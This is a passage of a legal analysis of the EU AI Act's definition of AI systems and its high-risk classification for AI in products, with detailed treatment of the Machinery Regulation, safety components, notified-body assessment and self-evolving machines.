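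Poretschkin puts the automated scorecard at level 3, inside the definition, and the manual one at level 1, where the answer is uncertain. Small human corrections, such as merging two similar bands, do not change the level. But if staff replace the algorithm's bands with their own, the system loses its capability to infer. A bank could therefore strengthen its case for being outside the Act without making its predictions noticeably worse. The dataset is smaller than those lenders typically use, but this does not affect the legal point.

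The Commission's reasons for some exclusions cause further problems. One reason is that a method has been in use for many years, which ICCL considers irrelevant. The Commission also excludes every system whose performance a basic statistical rule can achieve, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Taken literally, a neural network that predicts no better than an average would fall outside the Act because it works badly. Article 3(1) mentions neither age nor performance, and recital 12 does not use either as a test. Linklaters also objects to the weather-model example, because the exclusion seems to depend on the purpose of the machine learning rather than the technology.

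There is still a good case for having exclusions. Recital 12 requires a distinction between AI and "simpler traditional software systems". If every program that derives a number from data counted as AI, the Act would again cover much of ordinary statistics, as the 2021 annex would have done. Data Protection Report suggests that long-established methods may be outside because the Act is aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. Linklaters thinks the uncertainty may matter little in practice, since the sophisticated technology in highly regulated uses will often clearly be AI. Credit scoring is a counterexample, because the Act lists it as a high-risk use and lenders commonly rely on regression. These arguments justify excluding some software, but not deciding which software to exclude by a method's age or performance.

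The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, proposed a different test before the guidelines appeared. As *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* (2025) explains, the test considers how much data or expert knowledge went into development, how much know-how the system creates while operating, and how far its outputs are formally undetermined. This would give a reason to treat a large expert system differently from a PID controller, because the expert system contains far more human knowledge. But all three factors are matters of degree, so the test does not give manufacturers a clear threshold either. Speakers at the webinar also warned that the Commission's guidelines could classify spelling and grammar checkers as AI systems, so the guidelines may be too broad in some places and too narrow in others.

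### How people and courts apply the definition

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how employees classify systems under the Act. They built a web tool that leads users through questions, including whether a system has some autonomy and infers its responses instead of following only fixed rules. All 78 participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees. In the first phase, 11 classified a real project of their own while at least two researchers watched. The other 67 then used the tool alone, and the researchers analysed their clicks and questionnaire answers.

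The observed users often struggled to decide whether their project was an AI system. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with at least one question, and nine of those named the question about other EU product laws and third-party assessment. The definition was therefore not the only obstacle, and it may not have been the largest. Users opened definitions and examples more often than any other kind of help.

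The study does not show how consistently people classify systems, because each of the 11 observed participants had a different project. The researchers also did not score the answers for accuracy, and they collected their data before the guidelines appeared. A better test would give many people the same borderline cases, such as the self-tuning arm or the path planner, with and without the guidelines.

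The European Commission has said it will refine the guidelines as AI develops, and its official Tatjana Evas repeated this at a European Law Institute webinar in February 2025. In its May 2026 draft on high-risk classification, the Commission still referred readers to the July 2025 version of the guidelines.

Cases on the Act have begun to reach the Court of Justice. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identified two pending in May 2026. Both concern Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Smith thought that neither could succeed on that basis yet. In a case closer to the definition of an AI system, Bulgarian judges have asked whether "high-risk AI system" covers software that automatically simulates a road accident from data that an expert enters (MLex, *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court*, 2026). If the software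 only applies formulas that programmers wrote, it resembles the hand-tuned PID controller, and the court could decide that it is not an AI system without considering whether it is high-risk.

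## When AI inside a product counts as high-risk in the EU

A company whose product contains an AI system has to find out whether that system is high-risk. If it is, the provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and protect the system against cyberattacks.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(2) covers the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU law already regulates, so it usually matters more for robots.

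### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets both of these conditions:

1. *The product condition.* The provider intends the AI system to be a safety component of a product, or the AI system is itself a product. Either way, one of the EU laws in Annex I must cover the product.
2. *The assessment condition.* The product must undergo third-party conformity assessment under that law before it goes on the market.

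Annex I lists product laws, including those on lifts, toys, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, machinery, cars and aircraft. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so AI in a product that none of the listed laws covers cannot be high-risk under Article 6(1), however dangerous it is. Consumer products have no special exemption, and a software update, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk too.

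An AI system is itself a product if a company markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose and a law in Annex I regulates it directly. For example, software that diagnoses a disease can be a medical device in its own right. Such a system does not also have to be a safety component to count as high-risk, so its provider only has to check the assessment condition.

The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys, but almost none apply directly to products under the laws in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B, so AI in a factory robot can be high-risk even though most of the Act's duties do not apply to it.

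### What makes a component a safety component

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. The original definition included both routes but did not explain what a safety function was.

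The Commission regards the AI Act's definition of "safety component" as independent of those in other product laws, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox in *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*. The Machinery Regulation has its own definition, so a part can be a safety component under one law but not the other.

For the intent route, the evidence is the provider's stated intended purpose. The European Commission's examples of safety functions include stopping a machine from starting when the AI system detects abnormal behaviour, predicting when a safety-related part will wear out, and triggering a safe stop once danger has arisen. Supervising another safety system is also a safety function. But an AI system does not have a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated product.

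Evidence for the consequence route comes from the system's design and an analysis of how it can fail. The Commission counts false alarms, missed detections, delays, loss of function and gradual drift in performance as failures. The danger must be more than theoretical and must arise in the product in which the system works. An AI system endangers people if, for example, it keeps a machine in an unsafe state or blocks a protective response. Inconvenience and purely financial loss do not count.

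Harm to mental health counts if it is as serious as a trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to do everyday tasks. A talking toy could therefore qualify because of what it might say to a child, although the Commission gives no such example.

### Convenience functions that can still be dangerous

Manufacturers often add AI to make a product cheaper to run or more pleasant to use. The amendment adds two paragraphs to Article 6 to cover these systems. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if its users rely on it solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety".

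Suppose a washing machine has an AI system that chooses the spin speed. Its purpose is to improve performance, which is a reason to exclude it under Article 6(1a). The manufacturer must then consider what a wrong speed could do. The exclusion stands if the laundry would only come out wet, but if the drum could break loose and injure someone, Article 6(1b) makes the system a safety component.

The word "solely" limits the exclusion further. A camera system that counts boxes to speed up a warehouse and also watches for people has a safety function, so its provider cannot use the box counting to claim the exclusion. The word "automation" does not exempt every robot either. Recital 7 of the amendment lists automation, without qualification, among the functions that are not safety functions, but the binding text of Article 6(1a) excludes only the non-safety aspects of automation.

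Article 6(1a) seems to remove very little that Article 3(14) would have included. A system used only for convenience has no safety function, and Article 6(1b) restores it if its failure would endanger people. The main difference may concern property, because Article 3(14) covers danger to "persons or property" while Article 6(1b) refers only to "health and safety". An AI water-saving system whose failure could flood an empty kitchen meets the definition in Article 3(14), but Article 6(1a) excludes it and Article 6(1b) may not restore it. A lawyer could argue that "safety" includes the safety of property, as it seems to in Article 3(14). The Commission's draft counts damage to property, but the Commission wrote it before the amendment became law.

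### The Commission's worked cases

One of the European Commission's examples is a camera system that detects people in a robot cell, the area where an industrial robot works, and makes the robot slow down or stop. If the provider intends the system to prevent injury, it is a safety component, however likely it is to fail and whether or not the cell has other protection.

If the provider instead sold the same camera as a productivity tool that lets the robot slow down rather than stop whenever someone walks past, whether the camera was a safety component would depend on the rest of the robot's cell. If nothing else would stop the robot, the camera would be a safety component because a missed detection could injure a worker. If a separate light barrier cut the power as soon as anyone entered, the camera's failure might endanger nobody. The Commission does not discuss this variant, but it requires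 providers to assess the danger in the context of the product.

The lift-door system described earlier qualifies by consequence.

For household heating, the Commission compares two AI systems that both save energy. One adjusts how a gas appliance burns its fuel. It is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The other sets the heating schedule from the household's habits. It is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the rooms cold or raise the bill. A manufacturer of the first kind of system could therefore argue that it does not qualify if an independent device shuts off the burner before a fault becomes dangerous.

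A smart thermostat that learns a household's routines is not a safety component, for the same reason that the heating schedule is not. However, the Commission lists thermostats, smart door locks and child locks on appliances in a footnote as possible exceptions, depending on their design and foreseeable use, especially by children and vulnerable people. A provider that sells thermostats to care homes would therefore have to consider how an overheated room could harm a frail resident.

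The crop sprayer is the hardest case. An AI system chooses which parts of a field to spray, and its provider wants to use chemicals efficiently. The Commission considers that it could be a safety component because it might not take account of people nearby. But a system that was not designed to detect people may be working as intended when it sprays one, which is not obviously a "failure or malfunctioning". The Commission would probably answer that an instruction to spray an occupied area is an incorrect output, which it treats as a type of failure. On that view, the consequence route also includes AI systems that lack a safety feature they ought to have. An AI system that only forecasts the field's yield is not a safety component unless its failure could endanger people or property.

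These examples mostly show only whether the AI system is a safety component. For instance, the Commission does not say whether the sprayer must undergo third-party assessment, so a provider cannot conclude from the example alone that its sprayer is high-risk.

### When the manufacturer may assess its own product

Lifts meet the assessment condition because every procedure available for them involves a notified body. Other laws, including the Machinery Regulation and the EU's 2025 regulation on toy safety, let manufacturers of certain products do the whole assessment themselves, but only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant health and safety requirements. Companies and the Commission disagree about whether such a product "is required to undergo" third-party assessment.

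The European Commission holds that AI in a product can be high-risk even if the manufacturer is allowed to assess the product itself by applying harmonised standards. Many companies had assumed otherwise, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). The Commission argues that the choice of procedure gives manufacturers flexibility in proving that a product complies, but does not let them choose its risk class. Its test is whether the law subjects the product to "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale, which includes rules that allow self-assessment only under harmonised standards. The Commission also cites a recital of the toy regulation, which states that a manufacturer's choice to opt out of third-party assessment should not affect the classification.

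Suppose two companies make the same toy robot, with an AI system that stops the motor when a child's finger gets caught. For this kind of toy, a company can either apply the standards and assess the toy itself or go to a notified body. One company assesses the toy itself, and the other goes to a notified body. If that choice decided whether a toy was high-risk, the second toy would be high-risk and the first would not, although they are identical. If having the option of self-assessment kept a toy out of the high-risk class, neither toy would be high-risk, and Article 6(1) would have no effect on toys of this kind. The Commission's interpretation avoids both results.

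The wording of Article 6(1) is the best argument against the Commission's broad interpretation. In ordinary language, a product is not required to undergo an outside check if it can lawfully reach the market without one, and the phrase "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" does not come from the article. Osborne Clarke calls the interpretation expansive and expects it to make substantially more AI systems high-risk than a plain reading would. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) describes the class as "deliberately narrow" because a system must meet both conditions. The descriptions are compatible because the Commission interprets the assessment condition broadly but still requires the AI system to be a safety component or itself a product.

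The July amendment strengthens the Commission's position. Article 43(3) now provides that high-risk classification does not affect a manufacturer's choice of procedure, including any option to rely on harmonised standards. That provision would have little purpose if having the option already took an AI system out of the high-risk class.

Manufacturers can sometimes assess a high-risk toy themselves, without a notified body. Article 43(3) allows this only if they have also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. By October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the only published AI standard concerned quality management, which is a separate duty. If the other standards are not ready by August 2028, manufacturers that could otherwise assess their own products may need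 a notified body. This is hard to reconcile with another rule in Article 43(3), under which manufacturers need not choose third-party assessment only because of the AI.

Under the new Article 6(1c), third-party assessment does not count towards the assessment condition if a law requires it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference that cannot hurt anyone. EU radio law, for example, covers products that communicate by radio, including household devices with Wi-Fi. Manufacturers can assess the safety of these products themselves, even without harmonised standards, but may need an outside body to check how the product uses the radio spectrum. Without Article 6(1c), a Wi-Fi thermostat might have met the assessment condition because of that check.

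A thermostat covered only by radio law would therefore probably not be high-risk, even if its failure could endanger a resident. Radio law's own safety requirements would still apply.

### The draft and the amended law

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, as Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

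The Commission does not appear to have published final classification guidelines by early December 2026, so it is too early to know what it will change in response to the consultation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, lists a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights among the latest developments, but no final guidelines. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* describes one request for changes, from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, which warned that several examples in the draft could lead to inconsistent application of the Act.

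The law has changed since the Commission published its draft, but the draft already partly matches the amendment, which the EU institutions had agreed on 7 May, twelve days before publication. The Commission still quotes the old definition of a safety component, but it explains "safety function" in almost the same words as the new definition. It also excludes radio risks, but through the meaning of "safety component" rather than through the assessment condition, where the legislators put the exclusion. The Commission will need to correct this in the final version, and could also settle whether danger to property alone is enough under Article 6(1b).

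Even the final guidelines will not be binding, but market surveillance authorities will probably use them as a starting point. Secure Privacy therefore advises companies that classify a system differently to keep a written record of their reasons.

### Criticism from consumer groups and industry

The European consumer organisation BEUC has argued since the Act's early days that the Act covers too little. In *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), it asked for rules on systems outside the high-risk class, such as smart meters, connected toys and virtual assistants. In *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it opposed reopening the Act, arguing that this would expose consumers to unnecessary risks and more legal uncertainty.

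Such critics have a specific reason for concern because the provider controls the intended purpose. The provider of the robot-cell camera could avoid the intent route by removing every mention of injuries from its brochure. It could not avoid the consequence route this way, since a missed detection would be just as dangerous. Splitting the system into several modules may not help either. Arthur Cox reports that the draft also covers interconnected AI systems if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

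A more serious weakness is that the provider also carries out the failure analysis. Article 6(3) lets providers of systems listed in Annex III claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Article 6(1) sets no such duties for a provider that decides its AI is not a safety component. The product's technical file may contain the analysis, but an authority may not look at it until after the product has injured someone.

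Industry representatives, by contrast, objected in *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023) that Article 6 of the AI Act went beyond safety components and safety-relevant software. (The NLF, or New Legislative Framework, is the EU's common system of product rules.) They also feared that the Act would duplicate or contradict existing requirements. The amendment narrows the definition of a safety component, but this only partly answers the first objection, because an AI system that is itself a product can still be high-risk without being a safety component.

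The consequence route could also cover too many systems, because almost any AI system that moves a heavy or hot object can hurt someone if it fails. Article 6(1b) requires that a failure "would" endanger people, while the European Commission often writes "could", which is a lower threshold. The Commission excludes theoretical dangers but does not say how likely a danger has to be, so two careful engineers could disagree about whether the AI in the same boiler is high-risk.

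The assessment condition limits the overreach by removing many low-risk products, and the Commission expects most AI in smart home appliances to fall outside the high-risk class. Manufacturers can also avoid the consequence route by changing the design, for example by adding an independent cut-off, which makes the product safer, unlike a change to the sales material. The consequence route is therefore worth keeping despite its breadth, but the final guidelines should explain how far independent protection counts.

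To address the complaint about duplication, the amendment also requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027. These must identify where the AI Act's duties need not apply because a law in Section A already offers equivalent protection.

### When the duties start, and which products escape them

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Article 6(1) systems, delays of sixteen and twelve months according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A system that is high-risk by both routes appears to face the earlier date because it is also an Annex III system. If a law in Section A covers that system, its provider follows that law's assessment procedure.

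Notified bodies that already assess products under the laws in Section A must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin.

Article 111(2) exempts products already on sale. Recital 39 of the amendment extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model, as with the lift doors launched in July 2028.

The rule on later units is unusual, because EU product law normally goes by the date each unit reached the market. It also rests mainly on the recital, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. Article 111(2) refers only to systems that "have been placed on the market" before the date. A court would probably follow a recital this explicit, but a manufacturer that plans years of production around it takes some legal risk.

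It is also unclear which software changes end the exemption. Under the recital, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged" and the duties begin after a significant change, which leaves the status of minor changes open. Article 111(2) mentions only significant changes, so a bug fix should not end the exemption, though an update that lets a toy robot walk on stairs probably would. It is harder to say what happens if the manufacturer retrains the toy's neural network on new data every few months, because the hardware and purpose stay the same while the behaviour that made the AI system high-risk may change.

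## What counts as machinery in the EU

AI in a robot can be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act only if one of the listed product laws covers the robot. For a robot with powered arms, wheels or legs, that law is usually the Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Machines that reach the market under the 2006 directive before 20 January 2027 stay lawful, but units that reach the market later must meet the new rules, even if the model is old. The EU's July 2026 amendment of the AI Act also changed parts of the Machinery Regulation, but not its definitions.

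### The four conditions

In the basic case, machinery is an assembly that meets four conditions:

1. It consists of linked parts or components.
2. At least one of them moves.
3. It has a drive system, or its maker intends it to have one, that does not rely on direct human or animal effort.
4. The parts are joined together "for a specific application".

Nearly every physical robot meets the first three conditions. A server with a cooling fan might meet them too, but information technology equipment is excluded separately. Hand-powered lifting gear, such as a chain hoist, counts as machinery even though it fails the third condition.

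The fourth condition is the least certain. Recital 21 describes a product's specific application as "the well-defined operations for which the product is designed". Stacking boxes on a pallet is a well-defined operation. The plural "operations" suggests that a machine can have several, so an arm that both stacks and wraps boxes should meet the condition. The Regulation does not specify how precisely the maker must describe these operations, which matters most for a humanoid robot sold for almost any task.

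Machines that are arranged and controlled to work as a whole also count as one machine. If a company links a robot arm, a conveyor and a wrapping machine in this way, the whole line is machinery, and its manufacturer must assess the hazards that arise between the machines as well as those of each one.

### An arm without a gripper

Robot makers often sell industrial arms without a gripper because each buyer handles different goods. Such an arm has joints and motors but cannot pick anything up. It is "partly completed machinery", which the Regulation defines as an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself and is intended only to become part of machinery or of other equipment, thereby forming machinery.

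The maker of the arm has lighter duties than the manufacturer of a finished machine. It must meet the relevant safety requirements, prepare technical documentation, supply assembly instructions and sign a declaration of incorporation. It does not put the Regulation's CE marking on the arm, and the conformity assessment procedures do not apply to it. The company that adds the gripper and sets up the robot cell, usually called an integrator, becomes the manufacturer of the finished machine. It assesses the risks, signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. A warehouse operator that sets up a cell for its own use is also a manufacturer.

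The arm's maker can leave to the integrator only the requirements that nobody can meet before the arm becomes part of a larger machine. For example, the integrator decides how far the safety fence stands from the arm, because the distance depends on the size of the gripper and the load. But the maker must ensure the joints stop when they receive a stop command.

Unlike an arm without a gripper, an arm that lacks only the program for the application its manufacturer intended is already finished machinery. A manufacturer therefore cannot obtain the lighter duties by sending the software separately. Under recital 19, the manufacturer's conformity assessment must cover the program.

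An arm sold with a gripper but no planned application is harder to classify. Its maker could argue that it is partly completed machinery because it cannot yet perform a specific application. An inspector could argue that gripping and moving objects up to a stated weight is a specific application. The instructions and sales material would be important evidence.

### Exclusions that matter for robots

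The Regulation excludes motor vehicles that fall under the EU's approval rules for cars and lorries, and has similar exclusions for motorcycles and tractors. A driverless car is therefore excluded, but a robot arm mounted on a lorry is covered, because the exclusions do not extend to machinery mounted on a vehicle.

A delivery robot that does not fall under these approval rules is machinery, but recital 17 leaves out the risks of driving on public roads. A separate 2025 regulation covers those risks for mobile machinery that performs work. It does not cover machines designed to carry passengers or goods, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the minutes of an April 2025 discussion with national authorities and industry. The road risks of delivery robots therefore appear to remain a matter for national law.

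The Regulation also excludes weapons, and machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". A bomb-disposal robot designed for the police is excluded, but a four-legged inspection robot is not excluded just because a police force buys it. Recital 16 ties the weapons exclusion to weapons covered by the EU's firearms directive, to avoid regulating the same product twice. Article 2 excludes "weapons, including firearms" without that limit. If a company sold private guards a security robot with built-in pepper spray, Article 2 could be read to exclude the whole robot, while Recital 16 suggests that the Regulation still covers it unless the firearms directive does.

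Machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories is also excluded. This exclusion can cover a university's one-off prototype, but not an ordinary industrial arm in the same laboratory.

Under Article 9, the Regulation does not apply to risks that a more specific EU law covers. It still applies to a machine's other risks, so a manufacturer may have to follow both laws for one robot.

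### How Wi-Fi can move a robot vacuum cleaner to another law

A robot vacuum cleaner meets the definition of machinery because its motors turn wheels and a brush and its parts are joined together to clean floors. EU machinery law excludes it, however, if it is a household appliance "intended for domestic use" and falls within the scope of the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directive.

A vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. Recital 18 of the Machinery Regulation confirms that such appliances are outside the regulation, using washing machines with Wi-Fi as its example. The manufacturer instead follows radio law, which has its own safety requirements.

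Without any radio function, the same vacuum cleaner may remain machinery, because the exclusion covers appliances only "insofar as" one of the two directives applies to them. The low-voltage directive starts at 75 volts for direct current, far above the battery voltage of a typical robot vacuum, so only the vacuum's mains charger would fall under it.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner uses a learned camera system to stop its brush when a child's hand comes near. Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body might have to assess that system. Under radio law, the manufacturer can assess the product's safety itself. Adding Wi-Fi could therefore remove an independent check on a function unrelated to Wi-Fi. The child still has legal protection, but the difference in scrutiny is hard to justify by risk.

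If the company designs and sells the Wi-Fi model for cleaning hotels, the model is no longer intended for domestic use and counts as machinery, even if the hardware is identical. The exclusion also depends on the undefined term "household appliance", which fits a vacuum cleaner better than a home robot with two arms. The exclusion never covers electrically operated furniture, such as a motorised bed.

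### Safety components, including software

Besides machinery itself, the Regulation covers "related products", one of which is the safety component. A component of a machine, physical or digital, has to meet all of these conditions:

- Its maker designs or intends it to fulfil a safety function, meaning a function that serves a measure to remove or reduce a risk.
- A company places it on the market independently.
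- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine can work without it, or with a normal component in its place.

Software can meet all four conditions. For example, a company might separately sell a program that recognises people in camera images and stops a robot. The robot would still stack boxes without it. If the robot's manufacturer develops the same program and builds it in, the program is not a safety component under the Regulation, because nobody sells it separately.

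The AI Act defines "safety component" more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, and the European Commission treats the two definitions as separate. Under the AI Act, a system can qualify because its failure would be dangerous, even if it has no safety purpose. The definition also covers danger to property and systems built into a machine.

### Which machines need a notified body

Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts. Manufacturers can assess Part B products, such as certain circular saws and devices that detect people, themselves only if they follow harmonised standards in full. For Part A products, a notified body must always examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit.

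Part A has six entries. Four concern traditional dangers, such as vehicle lifts in garages and cartridge-operated tools. The other two concern machine learning:

- Item 5 covers safety components that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".
- Item 6 covers machinery with embedded systems of that kind, if nobody has placed those systems on the market independently. The assessment then concerns only those systems.

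An ordinary industrial arm is not in Annex I, although it can kill someone. A light barrier that stops the arm when a person enters belongs in Part B because it detects people. If a company replaces the light barrier with a camera system that uses machine learning, Part A may apply.

The two items may leave some learned controllers uncovered. Suppose a software company sells a neural network that both drives a robot arm and keeps it away from people. The arm cannot work without a controller, so the network may not be a safety component, which would put it outside item 5. It also appears to fall outside item 6 because the company sells it independently. An inspector could argue that the network is a safety component because a normal controller could replace it. The wording allows that argument, but companies that sell learned controllers would benefit from a clear rule.

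It is also unclear how the rules apply when an arm without a gripper contains a learned safety system. The conformity assessment procedures do not apply to partly completed machinery, so the arm's maker does not need a notified body. But the integrator's finished machine contains the system, so the integrator may need a third-party assessment of software that it did not write and may not be able to inspect.

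### Frozen models and "self-evolving behaviour"

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers usually freeze machine-learning systems before sale, so the systems do not change in the customer's factory. If items 5 and 6 cover these frozen systems, more manufacturers will need a notified body.

CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, argued in the April 2025 meeting that the phrase covers only AI that keeps learning after it enters service. It objected that otherwise even the most basic deterministic AI system would need outside validation if it performed a safety function. CEMA accepted third-party checks for systems that use machine learning and make unpredictable decisions.

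The Regulation's wording partly supports CEMA. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every trained model were self-evolving, the second property would add nothing to the first. Elsewhere, the Regulation uses similar words for change after the sale. Recital 32, for example, refers to risks that may arise during a product's lifecycle because of "an intended evolution of its behaviour".

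Certification bodies have read the phrase more broadly. The working definition in the Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* covers any software that uses machine learning and operates on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during operation. The institute considers such systems to be in Part A because of characteristics such as opacity and dependence on data, which a frozen model shares. Cristal Standards' *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, using the example of a pre-trained network that monitors a machine for anomalies and has to respond to patterns it has not encountered before. Both organisations are connected to certification services and would gain customers from a broad reading, just as CEMA's members would save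 money under a narrow one.

The Regulation's safety requirements also support the broad reading, because items 5 and 6 would apply to almost nothing if they covered only systems that keep learning. The requirements forbid changes to a machine's settings or rules, including during a learning phase, if those changes could lead to a hazardous situation. A safety function that keeps learning could become worse at recognising people, so few manufacturers could justify one. DGUV Test, the testing and certification body of Germany's accident insurers, similarly advises that continuously learning systems must have no dangerous influence on safety functions.

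The European Commission told CEMA that the test is whether a machine's action or reaction is predictable. If it is not, the machine has an "AI-powered safety feature". This probably includes most frozen neural networks, but "predictable" could mean either repeatable or foreseeable. A frozen network can be repeatable, giving the same output for the same input, even though nobody can foresee its output for a new input. According to an article in DGUV Forum (2025), AI systems are deterministic at their core but often seem otherwise from outside, because tiny changes in conditions can alter what they do. CEMA's phrase "basic deterministic" fits repeatability, but the Commission's concern with safety makes more sense if "predictable" means foreseeable.

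The three readings give different results for a system that stops a robot when a person comes near:

| How the system works | Learning after sale (CEMA) | Unpredictability (European Commission) | Any machine learning (Danish Technological Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer wrote all the rules | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Training set a few readable thresholds, then stopped | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
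| A neural network, frozen before sale | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| A neural network that learns in use | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The Commission's answer was a remark in a meeting and does not bind the courts. Officials said they could include the interpretation in the Guide to the Regulation, a non-binding handbook planned for publication by 20 January 2027. An editorial group was still drafting the Guide in April 2026, with AI among its topics, according to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The notified bodies also have a joint recommendation sheet on items 5 and 6, number 00.513 in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). A manufacturer would be wise to ask its notified body about that sheet before deciding how to proceed.

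Standards have not settled the matter either. The Commission asked for machinery standards on AI safety features in January 2025, but three months later a representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. There were still no harmonised standards on AI under the Regulation in August 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The delegated acts due by August 2028 could clarify the phrase, but the July amendment does not require them to.

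Until then, it is safer to assume that a frozen neural network with a safety function needs assessment by a notified body. The Commission and at least one notified body's parent organisation lean that way. A manufacturer that wrongly assumes this pays for an unnecessary assessment, whereas one that wrongly assumes the opposite sells machines without a legally required assessment, and authorities can order it to withdraw them.

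A certificate issued under the old directive remains valid until it expires, but the manufacturer still has to meet any new requirements that apply. The European Commission expects notified bodies to issue supplementary certificates that cover only the new requirements, such as those on AI or protection against cyberattacks.

### Requirements for machines whose behaviour changes

Whichever reading prevails, the safety requirements in Annex III apply to machinery whether or not a notified body is involved. Several concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy, and these do not mention machine learning. The warehouse arm that keeps adjusting its controller gains while it works might therefore have self-evolving logic under Annex III, even if it is not an AI system under the AI Act.

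Before the sale, the manufacturer has to set the limits of the machine's safety functions and assess the hazards it can foresee arising later as the machine's behaviour evolves. Recital 32 extends the assessment to software updates that the manufacturer already plans.

The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A stacking arm may therefore learn a better way to hold a box, but it may not reach into the aisle for a fallen box unless the manufacturer included the aisle in that space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. These requirements are easy to apply to an arm in a work cell and much harder to apply to a robot that takes spoken instructions for any household job.

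The Regulation also requires software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to be able to record data about their safety decisions, and those data must remain available for one year. Machinery in general must log the versions of safety software installed after the sale, and the log must cover five years from each upload. An authority can ask for both records to check compliance. The machine must also be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely and must collect evidence of changes to its software.

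Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also respond appropriately to people, for example to their words or gestures, and communicate to its operators "what it is going to do and why". Its manufacturer must consider both the risk of a collision and the psychological stress of working close to it. An arm could use a display or a light to show its next movement, but explaining why a neural network chose that movement is much more difficult. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, Annex III requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible.

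In the April 2025 meeting, the European Commission also said that AI that is not a safety feature would be outside the Regulation's scope. This is hard to reconcile with Annex III, which requires control systems in general to stay within their defined task. A learned controller that only chooses how to stack boxes still moves a heavy arm, so the manufacturer must include it in the risk assessment.

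### When a modification makes someone the manufacturer

Robots change after the sale, and the Regulation transfers the manufacturer's duties to anyone who makes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has reached the market or entered service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
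3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a factory installs another company's software to make its stacking arm move faster. The change is digital, the arm's manufacturer did not plan it, and a faster arm can hit harder. If the factory now has to add a light barrier and alter the safety control system to connect it, the modification is substantial. The factory must then repeat the conformity assessment for whatever the change affects and take responsibility for the result. If the factory only has to move a fixed fence back by half a metre, the modification is not substantial and the factory does not become the manufacturer.

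An update that the manufacturer planned from the start is not a substantial modification, because it fails the second condition. Learning that the manufacturer intended and assessed should not count either. Repairs and maintenance do not count if the machine still meets the requirements. People who modify their own machines for private use do not take on the manufacturer's duties.

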